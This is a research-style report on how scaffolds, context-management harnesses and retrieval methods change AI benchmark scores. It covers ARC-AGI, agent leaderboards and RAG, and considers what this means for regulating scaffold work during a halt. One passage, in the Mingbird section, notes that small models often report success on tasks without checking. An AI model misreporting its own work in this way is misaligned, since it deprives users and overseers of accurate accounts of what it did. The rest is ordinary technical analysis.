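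Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs from the leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The data have many gaps. On the 50-task benchmark, for instance, the leaderboard has 24 models but only 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so nearly every model ran in just one scaffold. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation comes from models, scaffolds, tasks and the fit between them.

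One of their measures, *inter-scaffold reliability*, describes how well two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models if both ran the same models on the same *n* tasks:

*ρ* = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *F* + *E*/*n*)

*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, and *T* is the variance from some models suiting some tasks. *F* is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds, and *E* is leftover noise. A value near 1 means that the choice of scaffold hardly affects the ranking. Adding tasks shrinks *T*/*n* and *E*/*n* towards zero but leaves *F* unchanged, so it can't fix a ranking that depends on the scaffold.

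The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test involving scientific code. At 0.151, noise and the fit between model and scaffold together contribute more than five times as much variance as the differences between models. The estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947, but the intervals don't overlap, so agreement between scaffolds appears to depend on the benchmark.

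When Hardy and colleagues pooled the nine benchmarks, they could not tell whether models or scaffolds caused more variation in overall scores, but they found an 84 per cent probability that scaffolds vary more than models do in which tasks they solve. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same average score but solve different tasks. This complicates any rule based on average effects, because a scaffold with no average gain might still improve one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. A regulator worried about that ability would have to test it directly.

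### A small test and an ordinary program

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) compared the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations with a simulated customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o attempted 15 tasks in each scaffold. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied with Sonnet in one scaffold but came last in another.

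A difference of 0.267 is four tasks out of 15. In four sets of 15 coin flips, the best and worst sets typically differ by about four heads, so chance alone could produce a gap of nearly this size if the models succeed about half the time. Using the same tasks in every scaffold removes some of the noise, but testing three models gives three chances of finding a large gap. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report that none of the differences is statistically significant and that the noise is about as large as the spread.

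Their main experiment is more informative. It uses their own benchmark, in which an agent collects trade records page by page from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates, and submits the result. The benchmark's original scaffold did all of this itself, including retrying failed requests. Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 points with it, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

A revised scaffold then left all those decisions to the model. On a task with many duplicate records, the four strongest of seven models still submitted perfect data in every run, but GPT-4o succeeded in two runs out of five, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B never did. With the original scaffold, all seven had submitted identical, correct data.

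With the scaffold, Llama went from always failing to always succeeding. But the scaffold is a data-collection program that works without AI, and software companies have written similar programs for decades. An effect test based only on Llama's score would count this as an enormous gain in AI capability, while an application test would exempt the scaffold because it does one specific job. Regulators could also run other scaffolds without a model. If a scaffold performs as well without a model as with one, the gain doesn't come from the AI.

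### Scaffolds for small models

Small models that run on a laptop also benefit from software that makes decisions for them. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is a scaffold for models with one to nine billion parameters. Such models often stop before writing the required file, repeat one action until the budget runs out, or report success without checking. Mingbird inspects the files itself and doesn't mark a task finished until its checks pass.

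One test compared Mingbird with three open-source scaffolds, using four models and 18 tasks per model, for a total of 288 combinations. Mingbird scored 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others scored 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With one model of about two billion parameters, Mingbird scored 0.821 and the best alternative scored 0.271. One of the other scaffolds made no tool calls in 21 of its 72 runs.

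Wang and Huang built both the scaffold and the tasks. They also note that the competing scaffolds were designed for large cloud models and Unix-like systems, while the tests used small models on Windows. The gap is therefore better evidence that those scaffolds suited the tests poorly than that scaffold design has progressed.

In a separate experiment of 162 runs, switching off most of the checks that Mingbird performs before it accepts a finished task lowered the average score by 0.152 (95 per cent interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same advice in the task instructions did not close the gap. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison of whole products because the rest of the scaffold stayed the same. The checks are ordinary programming too, since they test whether files exist and programs run.

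These results suggest that restricting scaffold work would have its largest measurable effect on weak models, which are widely available and which a compute threshold would not cover. They don't settle how much scaffolds matter to the most capable models.

### Models trained for a particular scaffold

Developers can achieve a good match between model and scaffold in two ways. They can adjust the scaffold to the model's habits without changing the weights, or train the model on sessions recorded in the scaffold, as Anthropic says it did for its standard tools. Which method produced the match can't be determined from a score alone.

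In *AGENCYBENCH*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested six models in three scaffolds: their own and two built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent software. The tasks include building games and websites, and another AI plays the user by telling the agent which requirements it has missed. The scaffold comparison used ten of the benchmark's 32 scenarios. The scores below are percentages of the available marks.

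| Model | Li and colleagues' scaffold | Anthropic's agent software | OpenAI's agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |

Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 20.5 percentage points, or 40 per cent, in Anthropic's software. Li and colleagues mistakenly report the gain as 20.5 per cent. GPT-5.2 did best in OpenAI's software, but by only 1.3 points. With ten scenarios, a difference of that size is probably noise.

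GPT-5.2, Gemini and Kimi did not improve in Anthropic's software, so it isn't simply the best of the three. Li and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training matched Claude to the software's tools and instructions. They also think the makers of GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 may have trained those models for Anthropic's way of working, which would explain why both did best in that software. Both ideas are plausible, but the study didn't test them and had no access to the models' training.

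METR's results suggest that a model doesn't always do best in its maker's scaffold. Opus 4.5 gained nothing measurable from Claude Code, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI named after Codex, appeared to do worse in that scaffold. The kind of task may matter. METR's agents work without human input, but Jurkovic points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and AgencyBench's simulated user is closer to that setting. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has run the same tasks with and without the simulated user in both scaffolds.

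A direct test would compare versions of a model from before and after its training on sessions from one scaffold, running both in that scaffold and in an unfamiliar one. If the training had fitted the model to that scaffold, the later version should improve more there than in the unfamiliar one. Model developers could do this easily, but outsiders rarely have access to the earlier version. Running GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex in both Codex and Triframe would be a rough substitute.

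If training does create much of the match between a model and its scaffold, the training test also affects scaffold work. During a halt, developers could keep using existing matches, but anyone who invented a very different scaffold would have only models that had not been trained to use it, and could not fully correct this without more post-training. A ban on new post-training methods might therefore also slow scaffold development, even if it never mentioned scaffolds.

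### What could explain the disagreement

Weak baselines are the best-supported explanation for the large gaps. Zhang and colleagues' ratio falls by more than half when the minimal scaffold is left out, and Wang and Huang's experiment confirms that removing useful checks lowers scores. METR compared only scaffolds in serious use and found no difference. Its good baselines may explain that result, but this is conjecture because no one has tested METR's ReAct and the minimal scaffold on the same tasks.

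These studies don't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that scaffolds matter most on long tasks. By the benchmark's estimates, 91 of the 100 tasks they used would take a human programmer less than an hour. METR's tasks include many that take people several hours, and there the commercial scaffolds had no advantage. Starace's results for Opus suggest that scaffolds matter more on harder tasks, but harder tasks aren't necessarily longer, and none of these studies varied length on its own.

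The samples are too small to show whether there is a real effect behind either result. The τ-bench gaps are about as large as chance would produce, and METR's results are uncertain enough that a gain of ten points could have gone undetected.

**Token and step limits** have been tested directly only once, in METR's rerun of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, where they made little difference. Jurkovic did not repeat the test for GPT-5 in Codex. In Zhang and colleagues' logs, models in the minimal scaffold often ran out of steps, so a higher limit, which the researchers didn't try, might have narrowed the gaps in their grid.

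The claim that some models work better in particular scaffolds has good statistical support, because Hardy and colleagues found that model rankings depended on the scaffold across several benchmarks. The cause is still conjecture. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR's February test therefore compared each commercial scaffold with whichever of METR's two scaffolds worked better for that model, which is a demanding baseline.

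The choice of baseline could decide the result of an effect test. The framework company from the earlier example could show that its new summariser adds almost nothing to a good scaffold, while a regulator could show that it adds ten points to a poor one. For a halt, as with compute-equivalent gain, the sensible baseline is the best scaffold available when the agreement starts. METR's comparison comes closest to using this baseline, and it found no clear gain. But it covers two models and compares products that existed at the same time, so it gives little indication of how much scaffolds could improve if developers spent several years without new models.

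## ARC Prize's separation of model from scaffold

An effect test needs a baseline, and the ARC Prize Foundation chooses one every time it publishes a score. The foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024, runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks. It wants its official scores to reflect the general ability of AI models, so it needs rules on how much outside code may surround a model during a test. It changed those rules in 2026, after OpenAI published an objection to its test setup.

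### Grids and games

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one task, a person might see spaceships with coloured particles inside, and the rule moves the particles to each ship's nose. The solver gets two guesses. ARC Prize tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks on about 400 people, and at least two people solved each task.

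ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>, up to a cap, where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

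### Land's system on ARC-AGI-2

The highest ARC-AGI-2 score at the start of February 2026 came from a scaffold built by one independent researcher. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the scaffold, which collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In eight attempts the model works from the grids as text, in ten it works from a picture of them, and in eleven it writes a program that performs the transformation. If the early attempts agree, the system skips the rest.

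Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the attempts. Each receives all the attempts and their reasoning in one long input and picks the two most likely answers, or combines parts of several attempts into a new one. A first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points.

ARC Prize ran the system on its semi-private set, 120 tasks that it doesn't publish, and announced the result on 3 February. Land compares it with other entries on the leaderboard at the time:

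| System | Score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Land's system | 72.9 | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro alone | 54.2 | $15.72 |
| Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0 | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 52.9 | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6 | $2.40 |

GPT-5.2 wrote 21 of the 29 attempts and did all the judging, so it is the best model to compare the scaffold with. The scaffold scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone and cost about 20 times as much. Land attributes part of the cost to failed calls to OpenAI's servers, and his own run on the public tasks cost $19.69 per task. In his abstract he lists Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model scoring 54.0 per cent, but in his table he credits that score to the company Poetiq. ARC Prize reports such scaffolded systems separately from commercial models, as "refinement solutions".

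In the public run, at least one attempt was right on 144 of the 167 test grids in the 120 public tasks. The full system solved 128, eight more than a majority vote over the same attempts would have solved. The judges therefore added eight, and most of the improvement over a single model probably came from making many different attempts. Land also tried giving the models detailed instructions on how to reason, but every version did worse on the hardest puzzles, and the final prompt is only a few sentences long.

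Land's lead lasted only days before Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent, up from 45.1 for an earlier version. Land had expected something like this. He predicts that the gap between a fixed scaffold and the best single model will usually narrow as models improve, though the same scaffold should also score higher with stronger models inside it.

### ARC-AGI-3's first rule and OpenAI's objection

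For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize at first kept scaffolds off its official leaderboard. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes this as a defence against two kinds of overfitting. *Task-specific* overfitting covers any system whose builders knew the public games and then tested it on them. *Domain-specific* overfitting covers anything made to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, including a scaffold for which people wrote strategies or merely chose the right tools. ARC Prize wanted to avoid measuring "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system, so it gave every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. The best score at release was 0.50 per cent.

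ARC Prize supports the rule with a test. It hired researchers to build general scaffolds while seeing only three of the 25 public games, then ran the scaffolds on all 25. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of the game TR87 but stayed at 0 on another game, BP35. The paper concludes that gains on known games do not carry over to unknown ones. But the researchers had seen neither TR87 nor BP35, so the example is better evidence that the scaffold generalised unevenly. That is a weaker reason for leaving scaffolds out, since models generalise unevenly too.

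In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to ARC Prize's software. OpenAI's models reason privately before they answer, but the official setup discarded this reasoning after each move. The model kept a record of its moves and some brief notes but lost the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages.

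OpenAI reran the public games with two features that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in its input for later moves, and *compaction* summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much output. A developer can turn on retained reasoning by sending the previous response's identifier with each new request.

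According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Chollet thought that scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark remained off limits but that general settings open to every customer were fair. He also accepted that parity between providers might be a problem. By September, ARC Prize had a second official setup.

### GPT-6 Astra in two official scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives scores for two setups on the semi-private games. The *Standard harness* uses the same minimal interface for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The *Provider Adapter harness* lets the provider's software manage the context. For Astra, OpenAI's software preserves the private reasoning between moves, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long histories.

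| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Cost | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The gap is mostly due to Astra finishing fewer games with the Standard scaffold. Across the public and semi-private games and all six settings, Astra solved only 167 combinations of game and setting with both scaffolds. If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at every setting, there were 480 combinations, and since the Provider Adapter runs were nearly perfect, Astra must have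 left most of the rest unfinished with the Standard scaffold.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every provider's model gets the same interface and has to decide for itself what to remember. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its own developer built for it.

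People confused the two almost at once. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9 per cent figure in its opening summary. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large increase.

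### Which scaffolds ARC Prize admits

ARC Prize's testing policy and its other pages sort systems roughly as follows.

| Where the score appears | What ARC Prize admits | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Verified leaderboard, ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | Selected models, mostly from large commercial providers | None: the model receives the task and returns a grid |
| Verified leaderboard, ARC-AGI-3 | The same | Standard or Provider Adapter, with a label |
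| Verified leaderboard, by selection | Exceptional open-source systems | The builder's own |
| Community Leaderboard | "General purpose and reproducible" systems | The builder's own |
| Prize competition | Agents that people build for these games | The builder's own |

ARC Prize also keeps tools such as code execution off by default and says it will declare any it allows. Even its Standard harness helps the model slightly. It extracts the chosen action from the reply and, according to ARC Prize's documentation, prompts the model again if a structured reply is invalid.

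"General purpose" is the hardest term to apply. ARC Prize's instructions for the Community Leaderboard say a method should plausibly work on games it has never seen, and they rule out hard-coded solutions and human answer keys. These rules leave much room for interpretation, as the entries in *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* show. One entry, baseline1, has a coding agent write a Python model of each game, check it and plan with it, which could work on many kinds of problem. Another contains nine skills that its makers extracted from competition logs. A third, ARC Prize's own "Human Intelligence Harness", includes as much human knowledge as possible, presumably to demonstrate what the rule is meant to exclude, and scores 95.3 per cent. OpenClaw, a general agent that ARC Prize adapted for the games, scores 5.2 per cent. Both scores are on public games.

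ARC Prize treats general code in almost the opposite way to the MIRI draft. ARC Prize welcomes general scaffolds as useful research and discounts code written for one benchmark because it is weak evidence of general ability. The draft exempts work for one application and raises concerns about general improvements. Both approaches require someone to decide whether a piece of code is general, and ARC Prize reserves that decision for itself.

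ARC Prize replaces some of its judgement with a numerical check. It accepts a submitted system's score only if the public and semi-private results are close, since a system tuned to the public tasks should do worse on the hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-2 the permitted difference is 3 percentage points. Land, who tuned his system on the public tasks, had a difference of 3.2 points, though the server problems and a ban on tool calls in the official run could explain it, and the limit may be newer than his submission. For ARC-AGI-3 the limit is 15 points, and ARC Prize's policy says the public games are expected to be harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls them materially easier, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores (13.3 per cent on the public games, 7.8 on the official test) fit the paper better. Overfitting is hard to detect from the gap between two sets without knowing which is harder.

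The spending limit needs judgement too. The policy says no semi-private run can cost more than $10,000, and all twelve of Astra's runs did.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model write and run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added combat rules, a model of the moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with the game. This code is specific to one game, but no person put knowledge of the game into it, so ARC Prize's original reason for excluding specific code doesn't apply. ARC Prize reports the result as the combined performance of model and tools because its human testers had no code interpreter.

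The rules are weakest for code that a provider runs on its own servers, where outsiders can't see it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls what happens behind a provider's interface a black box, and notes that a model might use tools there. It also predicts that the best general ideas will move from outside scaffolds into the providers' systems and then into the models. Its example is chain of thought, which began as outside software around GPT-3 and led to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. If a provider ran something like Land's 29 attempts on its own servers, ARC Prize would count the result as the model's score. A research ban that drew the boundary in the same place would let large developers do scaffold research that smaller companies, whose code runs outside the interface, could not.

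### Was the ability already in the model?

On one reading, the Provider Adapter only reveals what Astra could already do. The weights are the same in both scaffolds, and the adapter contains nothing about the games. OpenAI says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness tests them under conditions they were not trained for. People who played the games could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, so it can't have needed much deliberation at each step once it had its memory.

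The other reading is that managing context is itself a capability advance. In the Standard harness, Astra could write down anything, and ARC Prize was impressed by its notes, which used a compact algebraic shorthand for the state of the game and the next moves. It still failed many games that it solved with OpenAI's adapter. On this view, deciding what to remember is part of the task, so software that does it better makes the system more capable. Astra also used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter on the games it solved in both scaffolds, so the change would count under an effect test even if the scores had been equal.

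The first reading fits this gap better, mainly because of GPT-5.6 Sol. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached 38.3 per cent on the public games, while Astra with the same two features got nearly everything right on the semi-private ones. The games differ, and the details of the software may too, but most of the difference in scores must come from the models. A claim from the makers of Strands Agents, an open-source agent framework, also supports this reading. They report 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in their general-purpose software, against 30.16 on the official leaderboard. The higher figure is the vendor's own, and it would not be comparable with the official one if it came from the public games.

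Even so, a regulator could not ignore the second reading. Retained reasoning and compaction were already in OpenAI's products, so under a halt that used the best existing scaffolds as its baseline, they would not count as a gain for Astra. They would be a real gain for a model whose developer had never built them, and adding them is ordinary programming. ARC Prize could settle its dispute with OpenAI by publishing both scores with labels, but a regulator deciding whether to permit the work would have to choose one.

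## Retrieval augmentation: from a training method to a database query

In retrieval augmentation, software finds relevant documents written by other people and adds them to a model's input before it answers a question. Retained reasoning and compaction, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, instead keep the model's own earlier work in its input.

Some researchers build retrieval into the training of a new model, while many programmers write a database query and paste the result into a prompt. Both are called retrieval augmentation. According to *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025), the term dates from a 2020 paper whose system retrieved passages while generating text. REALM, a system published the same year, used retrieval at an earlier stage, during a model's main training run.

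### Retrieval as part of training

RETRO is the clearest example of retrieval as a training method. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, split a huge text collection into chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, an older neural network, turned each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a database stored the lists alongside the text. RETRO also reads its training text in 64-token chunks. For each one, the software fetches the stored chunks with the most similar numbers, together with the 64 tokens that followed each in its source document. Extra layers inside RETRO read the fetched text while the model predicts the next chunk, and training adjusts these layers along with the rest of the network.

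RETRO matched GPT-3 on a standard collection of test texts with 25 times fewer parameters. For models of 150 million to 7 billion parameters, retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger. Smaller models take less compute per token to train, so retrieval could greatly reduce the total FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance.

Even in RETRO, some of the gain needs no training. The BERT model used for retrieval stays fixed throughout, and Borgeaud and colleagues found that enlarging the database after training improved the model's performance. They trained RETRO with a database of 600 billion tokens and tested it with one of 1.75 trillion.

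Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the technique its name, started from finished models. Their retriever chose among 21 million passages of 100 words from Wikipedia, and a 400-million-parameter model, BART, wrote the answer. They fine-tuned the two together on questions and answers, without telling the retriever which passages were useful. In one version, the system estimates the probability of an answer by adding up over the retrieved passages:

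P(answer) = Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

Suppose the retriever gives passage A a probability of 0.7 and passage B 0.3, and BART would write the correct answer with probability 0.2 after reading A and 0.9 after reading B. The total probability of a correct answer is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. If the retriever swapped its two probabilities, the total would be 0.69. Training raises this total, so the retriever learns to give B a higher probability without any labels showing which passage to retrieve. Lewis and colleagues trained only BART and the part of the retriever that encodes the question. They kept the passage vectors fixed because recomputing 21 million of them during training takes a lot of compute.

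On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the system answered 44.5 per cent correctly, compared with 34.5 per cent for an 11-billion-parameter model that answered from memory. In a separate experiment on the development questions, the system scored 31.8 per cent with a classical keyword search in place of the retriever, 41.2 with the pre-trained retriever left unchanged, and 44.0 when Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever too. Most of the improvement over keyword search therefore came from using a retriever that already existed. On one fact-checking task, keyword search did best.

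### The common pipeline

In the most common kind of retrieval augmentation today, nobody trains anything. Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers questions about its staff handbook. An employee asks about parental leave, and the software goes through five steps, the first two of which it completes in advance:

1. It splits the handbook into 1,000 passages of about 100 words, since the whole document may be too long for the model's input.
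2. It builds an index, a data structure that makes the passages quick to search. For keyword search, the index lists which passages contain each word.
3. It scores the passages against the query "parental leave".
4. It selects the best few, often five. Some systems have a second model reorder the candidates first.
5. It inserts the selected text into the model's input, next to the question and an instruction to answer from the text.

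BM25, the usual formula for keyword scoring, takes its full name (Okapi BM25) from a search system built at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s. It adds up a score for each word in the query:

score = Σ IDF × *f* (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* (1 − *b* + *b* *L*/*A*))

IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

Here *f* is how often the word appears in the passage, *L* is the passage's length, and *A* is the average passage length. IDF uses *N*, the number of passages, and *n*, the number that contain the word, to give rare words more weight. The constant *k*, often 1.2, limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and *b*, usually 0.75, sets the penalty for long passages.

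If 9 of the 1,000 passages contain "parental" and 99 contain "leave", the weights are 4.66 and 2.31. Three passages then score as follows:

| Passage | Length | "parental" | "leave" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 1 | 2 | 4.66 × 2.2/2.2 + 2.31 × 4.4/3.2 | 7.83 |
| B | 200 words | 0 | 6 | 2.31 × 13.2/8.1 | 3.76 |
| C | 100 words | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

Passage A scores higher than B because it contains the rarer word, even though B uses "leave" six times. Passage C might say "mothers and fathers can take 16 weeks off after a birth", but BM25 can't find it because it shares no words with the query.

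Embedding search is meant to solve this problem. A neural network called an embedding model turns every passage into a list of numbers, as BERT did for RETRO, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the query the same way and returns the passages with the closest numbers, which could now include C. It may also return passages on the right topic that don't answer the question, and it can miss exact names and dates that a keyword search would catch. Embedding search also relies on a trained model, even if the company using it only downloads the model.

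### Changing only the retriever

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of search method matters, using 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Human annotators checked that the collection contained the evidence for each answer. Each agent could search any number of times, and each search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. Chen and colleagues ran each model once with BM25 and once with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model with eight billion parameters. The costs below are the total API charges for each model.

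| Model | BM25 (%) | Embedding search (%) | Cost with BM25 | Cost with embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | $400 | $361 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | $836 | $741 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | $107 | $90 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | $2,044 | $1,842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | $139 | $100 |

Every model did better with embedding search and cost less to run, because it made fewer searches and processed less text. GPT-5's cost per correct answer fell from about 86 cents to 62 cents. The older o3 with embedding search also beat GPT-5 with BM25, so in this test a better search tool helped more than upgrading from o3 to GPT-5.

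Retrieval could in principle help much more. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the documents that annotators had marked as evidence, it answered 93.5 per cent of the questions. No real search engine could match that, because the annotators knew the answers when they chose the documents. A simpler improvement, a tool that opens a whole document instead of its first 512 tokens, raised GPT-4.1's score with embedding search from 35.4 to 43.6 per cent.

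The embedding model's own training matters too. With the open model Qwen3-32B as the agent, accuracy rose from 4.1 to 7.8 to 10.4 per cent as the embedding model grew from 0.6 to 4 to 8 billion parameters. The advantage also depends on the collection. Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million other web pages, and Qwen3-32B's lead with embedding search over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. (These are small numbers of questions, since the model never got much more than 10 per cent of them right.)

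### Retrieval that doesn't help

The more basic comparison is with the same model without retrieval. In *CUE-R* (2026), Qwen-3 8B answered 22 per cent of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly without retrieval and 58 per cent with it. But in a pilot for *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), on 200 questions of which half came from HotpotQA, four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters all did worse with retrieval. Embedding search lowered their scores by 1.5 to 11 points. The two studies scored answers differently, which may explain part of the contradiction. In a follow-up test, the models received the right passages and still mostly failed to use them.

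Retrieval barely helps even larger models answer medical questions. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) compared several search methods and document collections. On questions with open-ended answers, the largest average gain for any model was 1.18 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, models with 70 billion parameters or more stayed within one or two points of their scores without retrieval, and smaller ones often got worse. Using a better model made much more difference than using a better search method. Plausibly, the larger models had already learned most of what the documents contained, though the study's scores alone can't confirm this.

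*MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent framework for research groups, reports that a pipeline inserting the five best abstracts lowered the accuracy of all three models tested by 18 to 31 percentage points. When the abstracts didn't contain the answer, the two Qwen models treated the information as unavailable and declined to answer, although they could sometimes have answered from memory. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, often produced no output. The framework instead uses a loop that searches again and checks the results.

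### Agents that search plain files

An agent that can search repeatedly may not need an index. Many coding agents rely on grep, a decades-old command that prints every line matching a pattern in a set of files. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the BrowseComp-Plus documents as ordinary files. On 100 of the benchmark's questions, GPT-5.4 nano scored as follows.

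| Search method | Correct (%) | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 index | 32 | 5.3 cents |
| Embedding index | 45 | 5.0 cents |
| Grep and a file reader | 61 | 3.6 cents |
| Full command line | 73 | 10.2 cents |

The agent with the full command line found 28 per cent of the key documents on average, against 57 per cent for the one with embedding search, but it could search inside the documents it found for an exact phrase and follow up on what it read. On all 830 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0 per cent with the embedding index and 80.0 per cent with file search, and the cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. This comparison is less well controlled because the file-search agent ran in Claude Code and the other in the benchmark's own scaffold.

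File search gets slower and less accurate as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of documents to 200,000, Claude's accuracy fell by 13.6 points, and at 400,000 it was only 37.5 per cent. An agent with file search can also do far worse than an index if the scaffold suits it badly. In an experiment on 150 questions in *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), the same model searched the same raw files in three scaffolds and scored 86.3, 82.3 and 43.9, while plain BM25 scored 82.1.

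*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on the scaffold. It compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about long chat histories. Grep scored higher for all ten pairs of model and scaffold when the results went straight into the model's input. When the scaffold instead saved the results to a file for the model to open, embedding search scored higher for five of the ten. This change alone cut GPT-5.4's score with grep in Codex from 93.1 to 55.2 per cent. These figures need caution because two of the paper's tables give different scores, 76.7 and 94.0 per cent, for what seems to be the same test of Claude Opus 4.6 with grep in Claude Code. One of the scaffolds also gave the model some embedding-search results at the start of every run, including the runs meant to test grep.

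Evidence from programming doesn't consistently favour either method. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Aktas (2026) reports that embedding search correctly answered 65.2 per cent of questions about code, against 46.2 per cent for a helper agent that explored with grep and returned a summary. Embedding search also cost less than half as much per correct answer. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 91 programming tasks with and without a more elaborate code index, and the safest conclusion is that the index didn't make the agent worse.

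### The two tests applied

The training test, based on whether work changes how models are trained, separates the three systems fairly well, but the effect test, based on capability and cost, does not order them in this way.

| System | What the developer trains | Training test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO | The whole model, with retrieval built in | Restricted | Restricted: gain like a tenfold larger model |
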